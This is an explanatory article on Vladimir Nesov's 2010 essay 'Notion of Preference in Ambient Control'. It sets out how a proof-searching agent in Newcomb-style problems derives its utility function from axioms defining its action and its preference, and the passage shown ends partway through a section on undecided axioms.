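# Vladimir Nesov's "Notion of Preference in Ambient Control"

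## The problem the post answers and where it came from

"Notion of Preference in Ambient Control" is a short technical essay in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Vladimir Nesov published it on 7 October 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality. He treats the agent as a program that reasons in formal logic, and takes its preference to be the axioms that define how good the actual outcome is. A decision problem then doesn't need to come with a list of possible worlds or a utility function that gives each option a number, because the agent derives both by proving how the goodness of the outcome depends on what it does.

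The essay continues a post from 5 September 2010. It makes little sense without that post's puzzle about how an agent can control something whose description has no parameter for the agent's choice.

### Newcomb's problem as a program

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a clear one holding $1,000. A predictor that is almost never wrong has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, or left it empty if it expected the agent to take both. Since the contents are already fixed, taking both boxes seems to add $1,000 whatever the opaque box holds. Yet agents who reason this way nearly always leave with $1,000, while agents who take only the opaque box nearly always leave with $1,000,000.

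Vladimir Slepnev, another LessWrong contributor, reduced the story to a few lines of code. The program that Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, gave for it comes to this, with the variables renamed and the conditions spelled out:

```
def world():
    clear_box = 1000
    if agent() == 2:          # the prediction
        opaque_box = 0
    else:
        opaque_box = 1000000
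    if agent() == 2:          # the choice
        return opaque_box + clear_box
    else:
        return opaque_box
```

The decision-maker is a second program, agent(). It outputs 1 to take only the opaque box and 2 to take both. The world program runs agent() twice, once for the prediction and once for the choice. If agent() outputs 1, world() returns 1,000,000; if agent() outputs 2, world() returns 1,000. Neither program is random, and agent() has the source code of both. The task is to write an agent() that makes world() return as high a number as possible for many different worlds, without knowing in advance which one will run it.

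Slepnev accepted that no agent can do well in every world that someone might write, because a world() could inspect the agent's source code, or count the computing cycles it uses, and punish a particular design. The task is reasonable only in worlds where nothing about the agent matters except its output.

### Control without a control variable

An ordinary control problem states how an outcome depends on certain variables, such as the setting of a throttle, and ranks the outcomes. Solving it means finding the settings that give the best outcome. Nesov (2010) pointed out in *Controlling Constant Programs* that world() has no such variable. Neither world() nor agent() takes any input, so each is a constant program, one whose code alone determines its output. The two calls to agent() inside world() can't serve as the variable, because a programmer could replace both with the full text of agent().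 The resulting program would compute the same number but have no single element to adjust.

This may seem a minor point, since the two calls are plainly visible in Slepnev's version. A commenter, Drahflow, asked why the agent should not replace every call with 1, run the program, do the same with 2, and keep the better answer. This works for world(), and Slepnev, facing much the same question under his own post, admitted that his more elaborate method added little in such cases. Nesov answered Drahflow by pointing to a second program, world2().

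The change in world2() is small. The prediction now comes from a program called agent2(), which the agent knows to give the same output as agent() but which need not resemble it in any other way. Drahflow's method now finds only one call to replace, the one at the moment of choice, and treats agent2() as part of the scenery. The payoffs then look like this:

| | Choice: opaque box only | Choice: both boxes |
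|---|---|---|
| agent2() predicts one box | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| agent2() predicts both | 0 | 1,000 |

The right-hand figure in each row is 1,000 larger, so the agent takes both boxes and gets 1,000. But agent() and agent2() always return the same value, so the outcomes 1,001,000 and 0 can never occur, which leaves only 1,000,000 and 1,000 to compare. An agent that looks for its own name or code in world2() finds only one of the two places where its decision affects the outcome.

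Nesov's third version, world3(action), makes the error even more tempting. It keeps agent2() as the predictor but replaces the remaining call to agent() with an explicit parameter, which receives agent()'s output. The situation is the same as in world2(), but the parameter now looks like the proper control variable, so a solver will naturally compare world3(1) with world3(2) while holding the prediction fixed. Nesov calls this "explicit dependence bias", the habit of favouring a dependence stated explicitly in the problem over one that the solver would have to work out. His remedy is to define a program without parameters that returns world3(agent()), ignore where the two parts were joined, and look for all the dependencies from scratch. Written out in full, this program is equivalent to world2().

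Nesov concludes from this that the statement of a decision problem should define the agent and the thing to be controlled, and leave the agent to infer from those definitions how the outcome depends on its decision. This gives the agent a difficult task that, in the usual formulation, whoever draws up the payoff table has already done. The example makes the task easier by stipulating that the agent knows agent2() matches agent(). No general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs give the same output, so without that stipulation the agent might never discover the link.

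Nesov had extended the idea in a comment under Slepnev's post. Suppose the prediction comes from agent1() and the choice from agent2(), while the agent knows its own code as agent3(). The world program then contains no copy of the agent. If the agent can prove the three programs equivalent, it can still decide as before. Nesov called such a fixed program for computing utility a prototype of the notion of preference, and in the October essay he generalised it from programs to axioms. Slepnev replied that he had deliberately left this idea out of his post because he preferred that Nesov or Wei Dai write it up.

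An agent without inputs can still respond to what it observes if its output is itself a program that takes observations as input. Nesov gave this answer when Will Sawin raised sensory observation in the comments on *Controlling Constant Programs*. The agent makes a single unconditional choice of a conditional rule. It remains a constant program, and it chooses the rule without regard to which observation it will receive.

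### From timeless to ambient decision theory

Choosing a policy in that way was by then a familiar idea on LessWrong and had grown out of the work of the site's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. In his timeless decision theory (TDT), an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the computation it runs, wherever that computation occurs. In Newcomb's problem, the computation occurs in both the agent and the prediction, so TDT recommends taking one box. Nesov traces his question to this proposal. If a decision affects the world through points besides the agent's actual location, someone has to find those points and write the right dependencies into the problem.

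Wei Dai had the agent find them. He saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish his theory soon, so in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) he set out an alternative, which became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). The agent is a program S, which receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data and must return an output Y. If S returns Y, every program that calls S with that input receives Y. The choice also affects any program that calls a different subroutine S′, if S′ is logically equivalent to S or even if it returns only the first bit of S's output. Nesov's agent2() is such an S′.

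The agent cares about a list of programs P1, P2 and so on, which may include the physical universe considered as a program. Its utility function U assigns a number to each possible list of execution histories ⟨E1, E2, …⟩, one history for each program. For every output Y that it might return, the agent forms a probability distribution P_Y over these lists, and it then returns the Y with the highest expected utility:

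Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) · U(⟨E1, E2, …⟩)

The theory is "updateless" because the agent does not first discard the possibilities that X rules out. Wei Dai's example is counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor called Omega tosses a coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Say the agent starts with $100 and Omega is never wrong. An agent that sees heads and discards the tails branch compares $0 with $100 and refuses. An updateless agent gives both branches their original weight of one half. It pays, because paying leaves it with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves it with $100 either way. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a LessWrong post of November 2010, describes this attitude with the phrase "You're all your copies at once."

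Everything in the formula depends on P_Y, and Wei Dai did not say how to compute it. He assumed that the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine", later called the mathematical intuition module, which somehow forms beliefs about what would follow logically from each output. He listed uncertainty about logic and mathematics as an open problem and called the use of expected utility a temporary placeholder. UDT therefore allowed for the influence of agent() on agent2() in principle, but had no method for detecting it.

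Slepnev supplied a method in which an agent searches for formal proofs of what world() returns given each of its own possible outputs, then chooses the output with the best proven result. He had earlier written a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Nesov considered that program important because it showed that an agent can find the proofs it needs to cooperate in a case that is far from trivial.

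Slepnev and Nesov each credited the other's work. In August 2010 Slepnev claimed priority only for his formalisation, saying that it built on Nesov's idea of ambient control, which built on UDT, which built on TDT. In September Nesov listed Slepnev's algorithm among the prior work for ambient control. These credits are compatible because the two men had been exchanging the ideas before either wrote his post. Slepnev's post expanded a comment that was itself a copy of an email to a decision theory mailing list.

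Nesov chose the word "ambient" because the agent's control does not start from any given place. The agent influences anything, anywhere, whose properties it can infer from statements about its own decision, and part of its work is to find out what it can influence. He calls the study of this kind of control ambient decision theory (ADT). *Ambient Decision Theory*, a wiki entry Nesov wrote with others, describes ADT as a variant of UDT that uses first-order logic in place of the mathematical intuition module. UDT's distinctive point is that an agent should not update away things it can still influence, whereas ADT emphasizes that an agent can control which mathematical structure a fixed definition defines. Wei Dai had come close to ADT's point when he suggested that an agent might have preferences over all mathematical structures, expressed through sentences of set theory.

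Nesov had not always seen the two theories as so close. In the discussion under AlephNeil's May 2010 explainer, *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?*, he objected that UDT does not look for copies of the agent and merely accepts a problem statement that lists them. Wei Dai replied that he had never intended this. In his examples, S stood for the agent's actual source code, which the agent knows, and the agent was supposed to consider anything logically related to that code. Nesov then withdrew the objection, writing that UDT was "secretly ambient control, expressed a notch less formally". He had mistaken the toy examples, with their visible calls to S, for the whole theory, much the same error he went on to describe with world3().

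Replacing intuition with proof makes the theory definite enough to program, but it gives up probabilities. The intuition module was meant to provide them so that an agent could act on a likely connection between its choice and the outcome, whereas a proof search either finds a proof or does not. Will Sawin saw this difficulty at once and said the most pressing question was what to do in complicated worlds where the agent cannot complete the proofs in reasonable time.

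### First-order logic

A first-order language is a fixed stock of symbols for describing objects. It has constant symbols, which name particular objects, and symbols for functions and relations, along with "and", "not", "if … then", "for every" and "there is". An axiom is a sentence of the language accepted as a starting point. A theory consists of axioms and everything that follows from them by the rules of inference. Peano arithmetic, which describes the whole numbers, and ZFC, the usual theory of sets, would both serve Nesov's purpose. Both can describe how a computer program runs, so "agent() outputs 1" becomes a sentence that one can try to prove.

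A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a fixed rule, so a machine can check it line by line. A model of a theory is a structure in which all the theory's axioms are true. Most theories of interest have many models, and a sentence may be true in some and false in others. If a sentence is true in every model of a theory, it can be proved from the axioms, a result called the completeness of first-order logic. A theory is consistent if its axioms don't lead to a contradiction. Every sentence follows from a contradiction. A sentence of the form "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false.

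We can also extend a theory by definition. In arithmetic, for example, we can add a new constant symbol c with the axiom c + 2 = 5. This fixes c as 3, although the symbol 3 doesn't appear in the axiom. Similarly, the code of a constant program determines the number it outputs, but a reader who has all of the code may still need to do a lot of work to find that number.

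## How the agent decides by proving things about itself

Slepnev's agent, in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, decides by searching for proofs. It goes through all formal proofs up to a fixed maximum length and notes every theorem of the form "if agent() outputs this action, then world() returns this value". At the end it takes the theorem with the highest value and outputs the action in its first half. In outline:

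```
def agent():
    best_action, best_value = 1, None
    for proof in all_proofs_up_to(MAX_LENGTH):
        if proof ends in "agent() == a implies world() == u":
            if best_value is None or u > best_value:
                best_action, best_value = a, u
    return best_action
```

One reader worried that this would never stop, since world() calls agent() and agent() studies world(). But the agent only checks proofs about the programs, without running them, and there are finitely many proofs below the maximum length, so the search must end. If it finds no suitable theorem, the agent can output anything, perhaps a random action. Slepnev called the scheme completely impractical, but he wanted to show that an agent that knows its own code completely can still consider what would happen if it acted differently.

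In Newcomb's problem, the agent needs two short proofs, one that output 1 leads to 1,000,000 and one that output 2 leads to 1,000. Each proof assumes the output and follows world()'s code from there, so neither depends on how agent() works internally. The agent compares the two values and outputs 1. In world2(), it also needs the fact, given in the problem, that agent2() always matches agent().

The agent outputs 1, so the theorem about outputting 2 has a false premise. That makes "if agent() outputs 2, then world() returns a trillion" just as true as the version with 1,000. The agent chooses well only because it finds the theorem with 1,000 and doesn't find the one with a trillion.

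A commenter under Slepnev's post worked out why. Let x be the action the agent outputs and y the other action. Assume that the agent's axioms are consistent and that the maximum proof length leaves room to extend short proofs a little. The agent can then prove only one value for x, the true one. If it could prove two different values for y, then y would imply a contradiction, from which anything follows, so the agent could also prove that y brings more than x. It would then output y, but we assumed that it outputs x. So it can prove at most one value for y too. The short proofs already give 1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 for two, so these are the only values the agent can prove, and it outputs 1.

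The agent can't use this reasoning to predict its own choice, because the reasoning assumes that the agent's axioms are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Someone outside the agent who assumes the axioms are consistent can predict the choice.

This becomes a limitation when two such agents have to predict each other. Another commenter tried to show that they would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. He argued that if there is a short proof that each cooperates exactly when the other does, then each can prove that cooperating gives a higher payoff than betraying, so both cooperate. Slepnev objected to the last step. To prove that such an agent will cooperate, one must prove that it won't find a theorem that betrayal gives an even higher payoff, and that again requires the consistency of its proof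 system. His earlier program for the Prisoner's Dilemma avoided this difficulty because it cooperated as soon as it found one particular kind of proof, without comparing payoffs. Slepnev thought the new method handled problems like Newcomb's, where the predictor responds only to the agent's output, but he doubted it would extend to games in general.

### Two new constants

Nesov (2010), in *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control*, keeps the search but has the agent work in a background theory such as Peano arithmetic or ZFC. The agent reasons with the theory by starting from its axioms and applying its rules of inference. Nesov gave this explanation to a reader who objected that these theories are sets of axioms and have nothing to do with how an agent reasons. Nesov extends the theory by defining two constant symbols, A for the actual action and O for the actual outcome.

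A statement that connects the two, such as

[A = 1 ⇒ O = 1,000,000],

is a moral argument, where the arrow stands for "if … then". "Moral" here has nothing to do with ethics. A moral argument gives the agent grounds for an action. In his September post Nesov had used the term for the two Newcomb statements joined by "and", which together justify taking one box. In October each statement counts separately, and the agent collects as many as it can before it must act. It then performs the action whose moral argument promises the best outcome.

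The definition of A depends on a standard result about computation. When a program halts, its run is a finite calculation, and a theory that can handle sums and products of particular numbers can reproduce that calculation as a proof. Even Robinson arithmetic, or Q, is strong enough. Q is a weak relative of Peano arithmetic that lacks induction, the principle for proving that something holds of every number. For each recursive function, meaning each function that a program can compute, there is a formula that represents it in Q. Since agent() takes no input, its formula w(x) has one blank and can be read as "agent() outputs x". It behaves as follows:

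- If agent() outputs n, then Q proves w(n).
- If agent() outputs something other than n, then Q proves that w(n) is false.

We can also choose w so that the theory proves that at most one number satisfies it. Nesov defines A by the axiom w(A), which states that A is whatever agent() outputs. A similar formula for world() defines O.

It follows that if the agent actually takes one box, its theory proves A = 1. The first property gives w(1), the definition gives w(A), and only one number can satisfy w, so A = 1. When a program halts, a record of its run can always serve as a proof of what it outputs. A commenter on the essay found the result hard to accept because a theory like Peano arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, but that incompleteness doesn't affect statements about the output of a halting program.

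### True, provable and proved in time

By completeness, every statement that is true in all models of the agent's theory has a proof. But the agent won't find every proof, because it has to stop and act. Nesov lists several ways to make it stop: a limit on the number of proof steps, a time limit, or a set of "sufficient arguments", where proving any one of them ends the search. The statements the agent proves before stopping are agent-provable, and they are only some of the statements its theory can prove.

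The table below shows the status of some statements for an agent that takes one box in Newcomb's problem, assuming the agent's theory is consistent. The first column refers to the standard model of arithmetic, which is the ordinary whole numbers.

| Statement | True in the standard model | Provable in the theory | Agent-provable |
|---|---|---|---|
| If A = 1, then O = 1,000,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
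| If A = 2, then O = 1,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A = 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| If A = 2, then O = 1,000,000,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| The theory is consistent | Yes | No | No |

The fourth row is provable because A = 1 is provable. Once the theory rules out A = 2, it proves every statement of the form "if A = 2, then X". The agent is safe only as long as it hasn't ruled out A = 2 itself. Until then, A = 2 has a definite and sensible consequence for the agent, an outcome of 1,000, even though the full theory shows that A = 2 is impossible. Nesov uses this to explain the sense in which the agent "could" have taken both boxes. The theory contains no second world in which it does so, but the agent stops before it can find the inconsistency.

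A commenter under Slepnev's post drew a similar lesson from the action the agent does take, writing that "decision making is all about lack of logical transparency." When the agent proves that one box gives 1,000,000 and then takes one box, the theory already implied that world() returns 1,000,000, but the agent had not worked that out.

Such an agent can choose badly even when it relies on true statements. In another example from the same thread, the world returns 1,000 if the agent outputs 1, and 5 otherwise. Suppose that a subroutine, instead of searching for proofs, gives the agent two statements, that if it outputs 1 it gets 1, and that if it outputs 2 it gets 5. The agent outputs 2 and gets 5. Both statements are true, the first because the agent never outputs 1, but the agent gets 995 less than it could have. A long enough proof search would have found the easy proof that outputting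 1 brings 1,000.

### What the agent must not prove

The obvious proof of A = 1 copies out the agent's entire run, including its search, so it is much too long for the agent to find. That doesn't fully explain the No beside A = 1 in the table, because there might be a shorter proof. Nesov argues that if the agent found one with time to spare, its theory would have to be inconsistent.

Suppose the payoffs are Newcomb's, the theory is consistent, and the agent proves A = 1 while it still has time.

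1. From A = 1 it follows that A = 2 is false.
2. The agent can therefore prove [A = 2 ⇒ O = 1,000,000,000], since the premise is false.
3. This promises more than the 1,000,000 for one box, so the agent takes both boxes.
4. Since the agent takes both boxes, the theory proves A = 2. It already proves A = 1, so it is inconsistent, contrary to the assumption.

Because the agent acts, the definition of A makes A = 2 a theorem whether or not the agent derives it, and in this story the agent never does. The argument therefore doesn't need an extra rule that lets the agent infer A = 2 from its own moral arguments. One reader at first thought it did, and asked why anyone would give the agent such a rule.

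Will Sawin had made much the same argument a month earlier, in the comments on *Controlling Constant Programs*. Nisan, another commenter, had supposed that the agent has an axiom for deducing its action from the moral arguments. Nesov replied that the agent needs no such axiom because its code performs the action. Sawin added that the agent had better not deduce its action, since it could then prove an enormous payoff for the other action and would take that one instead. He allowed an exception for a proof so close to the maximum length that the agent has no room to extend it. Nesov wasn't sure at first that there was a general barrier to the agent deducing its action, because he was thinking of an agent that keeps reasoning after settling its decision. But he agreed that an agent that can still change its mind can't prove that it won't.

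The theory can also become inconsistent if the agent proves the outcome before deciding. Suppose the agent has proved O = 1,000,000 and also finds the short proof that A = 2 implies O = 1,000. It can then prove that A = 2 implies both O = 1,000,000 and O = 1,000. Because these contradict each other, A = 2 also implies O = 1,000,000,000, so the agent takes both boxes. Now A = 2 is true, so O must equal both 1,000,000 and 1,000, and the theory is inconsistent.

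This second argument works only if the agent infers an outcome different from the one it already knows. If every action leads to the same outcome, the agent can know that outcome without harm, because it has nothing to control.

Both arguments also depend on the agent having time left, a condition Nesov does not formalise. They show that a consistent agent won't prove its own action early in its search, but they don't describe a mechanism that prevents it from doing so. The chicken rule later supplied that mechanism.

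### Sense and denotation

An agent that must not know the values of A and O can still reason about them through their definitions. Nesov discusses this under the heading "Sense and denotation", terms from the philosopher Gottlob Frege. The denotation of an expression is the thing it stands for, and its sense is the way it picks that thing out. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both denote Venus, but astronomers had to discover this. Similarly, A and 1 denote the same number when the agent takes one box, but the agent knows A only as the output of a certain program.

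The denotations are just numbers, so what the agent can learn depends on the definitions. If the agent takes one box, world() has the same output as a program that consists of the single line "return 1000000". From the one-line program, however, the agent could prove only that the outcome is 1,000,000 whatever it does, which would give it no reason to prefer either action. The code of world() lets it prove that the outcome varies with the action.

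One commenter pointed out that many programs can compute the same thing, and an agent with limited resources may be able to prove a fact about one but not about another. The commenter suggested working with the function computed instead of the particular program. Nesov kept the program because world() has no input. Without its code, only one number would be left, and the agent can't decide anything from that. Two definitions of the same outcome may therefore lead an agent to different choices, and whoever writes the problem has to choose between them.

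Similarly, the agent's action can be defined by transcribing the agent's code or in any other way that specifies the same value, even if the definition gives no procedure for calculating it.

### Actions as pieces of text

The agent holds a set of moral arguments, each with an action in its first half. To act on one, it must recognise the action and carry it out. Nesov therefore gives the agent a fixed list of formulas that count as possible actions. The agent compares the text of a moral argument with this list, without considering what the formulas mean.

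He illustrated this in the comments with a table of actions in which the formulas "2+2" and "5" both stand for "pull the second lever", while "4" and "A" have no entry. The entries don't follow arithmetic, where 2+2 equals 4 and not 5. An agent that arrives at a moral argument about "4" can't act on it, although it could act on the same argument with "2+2" in place of "4".

The symbol A is not on the list. The agent can't carry out an instruction to do A, because A means "whatever I in fact do" and the agent doesn't yet know what that is. If A were allowed, the agent could immediately prove [A = A ⇒ O = O], which is true but gives no guidance. Possible outcomes need their own list for a similar reason. The agent has to rank the outcomes in its moral arguments, and it can't rank "whatever in fact results" against 1,000.

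So the agent looks for a formula B on the list for which it can prove a moral argument of the form [A = B ⇒ O = some good outcome], and then performs B. Once the agent performs B, A = B is a theorem of its theory, but the agent acts without having proved it.

A commenter had read Nesov's remark that the agent can't perform A as a restatement of the earlier result that it can't prove A equal to any particular action. Nesov said these were separate claims. Even if the agent somehow proved A = 1, the formula A would still not be on the list, so the agent would have to perform 1.

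### Where the choice rule belongs

The instruction to take the action with the best promised outcome appears in the agent's program but not among its axioms. A commenter under Slepnev's post thought it would be tidier to include it. With W for what world() returns, and the actions numbered as before, the proposal had three axioms:

1. A = 1 or A = 2.
2. Either A = 1 and W = 1,000,000, or A = 2 and W = 1,000.
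3. If one action implies a higher value of W than another action does, then A is not the other action.

The second axiom gives [A = 1 ⇒ W = 1,000,000] and [A = 2 ⇒ W = 1,000]. The third then rules out A = 2, so the first leaves A = 1. The agent seems to have deduced the right decision in four lines, without believing anything false.

Nesov objected to two of the axioms. The second states how the payoff depends on the agent's action, although working this out is most of the task of deciding. The third makes the system inconsistent. Once the agent has derived A = 1, it knows that A = 2 is false, so it can prove [A = 2 ⇒ W = 1,000,000,000]. Because this payoff is higher than the one in [A = 1 ⇒ W = 1,000,000], the third axiom rules out A = 1 as well.

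The commenter asked why an agent shouldn't know that it maximises utility. Nesov replied that it may know this, but can't use the knowledge while working out how the outcome depends on its decision. The rule for turning arguments into actions has to stay outside the theory that produces the arguments. People who study the agent can use the rule to check whether it is doing well. The commenter accepted the contradiction and considered having the third axiom refer to a separate "final" action, but then saw no good reason for the payoffs to depend on A instead of the final action.

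Another proposal in the thread replaced the agent's own action with a variable X that ranges over all possible agents. Any X that takes one box receives 1,000,000, and any X that takes both receives 1,000. The agent works out which X receives the most and copies that X's decision. A comment on the October essay recommended this approach because it puts maximisation inside the proof system and lets the agent prove facts about its true decision without contradiction.

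It avoids the contradiction above, since learning what the best X does doesn't imply anything false about the others. But someone has to write the payoff as a function of X, which brings back the explicit parameter that Nesov had removed. Whoever writes that function for world2() could again overlook agent2() and let X replace only the visible call to agent().

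## Preference as the definition of utility

Nesov's agent also ends up with a function from actions to payoffs, but it has to derive that function from a definition of the outcome that need not mention the agent's action. In much of the October essay, Nesov works out how general such a definition can be.

### From a program to a set of axioms

In Newcomb's problem a program computes the outcome O, but since the agent only proves statements about O, any collection of axioms about O can define it instead. Nesov calls this more general kind of definition a world concept, in contrast to a world program. Since a program is no longer required, O can be any mathematical structure, such as a real number or an infinite set, not just a finite number.

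Some things are easier to define than to compute. A commenter on the essay gave the example of Newton's laws, which ZFC can express but which, in the commenter's view, no program can compute. An agent could still derive the conservation of energy from them and use it. A LessWrong post, *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT*, relies on another such object, the universal prior, a probability distribution that gives each finite string of 0s and 1s roughly the chance that a random program prints it. No program can compute this distribution exactly, but some of the programs that contribute to it simulate worlds containing the agent, so the agent's actions affect what those programs print. The post proposes an agent that prefers some strings to others and acts to make the preferred ones more probable.

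Nesov's next step is to drop outcomes altogether. The agent uses them only to rank its moral arguments, the proved statements about what follows from each action, so nothing about an outcome matters except how good it is. He therefore replaces O with U, the actual utility, and a moral argument becomes

[A = 1 ⇒ U = 1,000,000].

In Newcomb's problem this changes only a letter, because the outcome was already a sum of money. Slepnev remarked that the program world() was called utility() in the email that his post grew out of.

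U needs a definition, just as O did. Nesov calls the axioms that define U the agent's preference, and the agent itself is the axioms that define A. In Newcomb's problem, the preference is the single axiom that U is the output of world(). It contains no list of options and makes no comparisons. The preference is this axiom and not the value of U, which is 1,000,000 if the agent takes one box.

A reader of the September post suggested renaming agent() to choice(), because world() seemed to contain everything else about the agent, including what it wanted. Nesov replied that world() was indeed part of the agent and would become its preference in the next post, which he admitted was not an obvious step. He also said that agent() had to remain a program. The October essay allows axioms of any form to define A, but this loosens only the requirements on how the agent is described, and something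 still has to run the proof search and act on the result.

### How this differs from a ranking

Philosophers and economists usually mean something else by "preference". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective comparisons of the form "this agent prefers X to Y". On the modern view it describes, these comparisons are basic, and theorists construct a utility function to reflect them. Nesov had once used a similar notion, defining preference as an order on lotteries over possible worlds, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. In the October essay, the axioms for U come first, and the agent ranks its actions by proving statements from them.

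The essay's approach still requires a ranking of possible utilities. But if the utilities are numbers, the ranking is just the rule that more is better, which is the same for a miser and a philanthropist. The two differ in how their axioms define U.

An agent can therefore have a definite preference without yet knowing which of two actions it prefers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person's preference ranking may similarly have gaps that can be filled in only one way, because reflection or logical inference would reveal a complete ranking behind it. Nesov's agent is normally in this condition until it decides.

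Observation therefore can't teach the agent anything new about its preference. Under the September post, Nesov said that preference doesn't change and the agent can only work out more of what that preference implies. Observations matter because the agent's plans can depend on them.

Nesov added that a logical theory could define the outcome instead of a program. The commenter who wanted to work with the function computed, rather than with any particular program, accepted that this removed much of the arbitrariness in choosing a program, but pointed out that there were still many deductive systems to choose from. Nesov said he would not settle that choice. The objection still has some force, because two agents with the same axioms for U but different background theories may be able to prove different things about U. The agent does find a function of the kind the commenter wanted, but only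 at the end of its reasoning.

### Merging axioms

The axioms for A generally don't mention utility, and the axioms for U generally don't mention A. Moral arguments connect the two. One commenter found this confusing and took the actual utility to be, by definition, the largest number that any moral argument promises. Nesov cleared this up by naming the parts:

- S is the background theory, such as ZFC.
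- AX is the set of axioms that define A.
- UX is the set of axioms that define U, which is the preference.
- M is the set of moral arguments that the agent proves.

The agent starts from S+AX+UX and derives M. Nesov observes that S+AX+M then defines U just as well as S+AX+UX did, so we can forget about UX.

For the agent that chooses one box, M contains [A = 1 ⇒ U = 1,000,000] and [A = 2 ⇒ U = 1,000]. The theory S+AX proves A = 1, although the agent doesn't find that proof before acting. Together, A = 1 and the first moral argument imply U = 1,000,000, the same value that UX gives. The second moral argument has a false premise, so it doesn't help determine U.

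This works only if M includes a moral argument about the action the agent actually takes. If the agent must choose among the actions that appear in M, this condition holds automatically, and the agent doesn't need to know in advance which argument will be about the action it takes.

The commenter asked why anyone would think in terms of S+AX+M, since S+AX+UX better reflects how the agent reasons. Nesov agreed that the agent starts from S+AX+UX, but said that replacing UX with M shows what the reasoning is for. The agent begins with a utility defined separately from its action and ends with the same utility expressed in terms of its action, which it can use to choose. M can't replace UX in general, because it contains nothing about actions for which the agent found no argument.

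### The utility function as something to find

An agent with a billion possible actions can't prove a separate moral argument for each. Nesov therefore defines a utility function, which packs all the moral arguments into one object. A function F is a utility function if it meets two conditions:

1. The agent proves F(A) = U.
2. For each possible action X, the agent can prove F(X) = Z for some possible utility Z.

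In Newcomb's problem, F(1) = 1,000,000 and F(2) = 1,000. The agent establishes the first condition from its two moral arguments and the fact that A is either 1 or 2, since U = F(A) in both cases. The second condition holds because F is a short table. The agent can also recover the moral arguments from F, because if A = X, then U = F(A) = F(X).

The gain is clearer when there are many actions. Suppose the agent may output any whole number from 1 to a billion and proves that U = 100A − A². That single proof gives it F(x) = 100x − x², and it then only has to maximise F, which is highest at x = 50, where it equals 2,500. Nesov therefore describes decision-making as maximising a utility function that the agent program and the preference define implicitly.

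Without the second condition, a useless function would qualify, such as K(x) = U for every x. The agent can prove K(A) = U at once, but it can't determine K(1) without knowing the actual utility. Nesov clarified his definition after publication to exclude functions like this.

He then shows that the utility function is unique on the possible actions. Suppose F and G both qualify, and let X be any possible action.

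1. The agent can prove [A = X ⇒ U = F(X)] and [A = X ⇒ U = G(X)].
2. If F(X) and G(X) are different numbers, A = X leads to a contradiction.
3. The agent can then prove that A is not X.
4. If the agent can't prove any possible action impossible before it acts, F(X) and G(X) must be equal.

The result depends on the assumption in the last step. If an agent does prove an action impossible, it can assign that action any utility. Later work tried to fix this flaw.

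Even when the assumption holds, uniqueness can seem surprising. Suppose again that the agent takes one box, and consider a rival function with G(1) = 1,000,000 and G(2) = 5. G meets the second condition. Since A is 1 and U is 1,000,000, the equation G(A) = U is true, and it is also a theorem of the agent's full theory. G is wrong only for action 2, which the agent never takes.

The agent nevertheless can't use G, because it can't prove G(A) = U in time. It has already proved F(A) = U, so a proof of G(A) = U would give it F(A) = G(A). The two functions agree only at 1, so it could conclude that A = 1, but a consistent agent with time to spare can't prove its own action.

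Nesov notes that the test for a utility function concerns only its value at the actual action, yet it fixes the function's value at every possible action, because the agent doesn't know which action is the actual one. To prove F(A) = U, the agent needs a function F that gives the right utility whichever possible action A turns out to be.

### Possible worlds and logical determinism

A textbook decision problem comes with a set of possible worlds and a utility for each. Nesov instead defines possible worlds as the possible outcomes that appear in the moral arguments the agent has proved. In Newcomb's problem, we may count every whole number as a possible outcome, but only 1,000,000 and 1,000 are possible worlds. The set of possible worlds can have a structure that the full set of possible outcomes lacks. In Nesov's example, the possible outcomes are the integers and the possible worlds are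 all prime.

In September, Nesov had already argued that a decision problem needn't assign utilities to counterfactual worlds, those that would have resulted from actions not taken. The agent can value only the actual environment. The other worlds seem to have value because of the agent's moral arguments, most of which have false premises.

Since axioms can replace the world program, the agent can control a definition. The axioms stay fixed, and the agent's choice determines which structure they define. Controlling a car requires some regularity inside the car, so that pressing the pedal leads to higher speed. Ambient control requires only what Nesov calls "logical" determinism, the step from a definition to the thing defined. That thing may be random, or have no time or causes in it. Anything can in principle be defined by axioms, so Nesov concludes that nothing is in principle exempt from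 ambient control. Still, the agent's actions make no difference to many things. If U is the number 2 + 2, every action leads to U = 4, so there is only one possible world and the definition is constant with respect to the agent.

In another discussion, a commenter thought this used the word "control" too broadly. Whether the number of his open eyes is odd or even is a function of what he does, but he wouldn't say he controls that abstract fact, though he would say he controlled a lamp wired to light up accordingly. Nesov replied that the notion of control is meant to present the consequences of possible decisions so that preference can evaluate them, so it has to cover abstractions if someone can value them. The commenter still worried that people might value an action differently depending on whether they described its result as something they controlled or as one of infinitely many abstract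 functions of what they did. The axioms for U determine which of those functions matter within a given decision problem, but they don't help someone who has yet to decide what the axioms should be.

Another worry in the discussion was that preferences about infinite abstractions would add all the problems of the philosophy of mathematics to those of ethics. Nesov called the prospect "scary" and said he had hoped to avoid it by limiting preference to the behaviour of programs, as UDT does. But if a person cares about something that isn't a program, that concern may be hard to restate in terms of programs, and the translation may even be undecidable. He preferred to leave the translation to the agent as part of making its decision.

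### When the axioms leave U undecided

A program that halts always determines its output, but axioms may not determine the value they define. The continuum hypothesis states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. If ZFC is consistent, it can neither prove nor refute the hypothesis. So if U is defined as 1 when the hypothesis holds and 0 when it doesn't, U is 1 in some models of ZFC and 0 in others.

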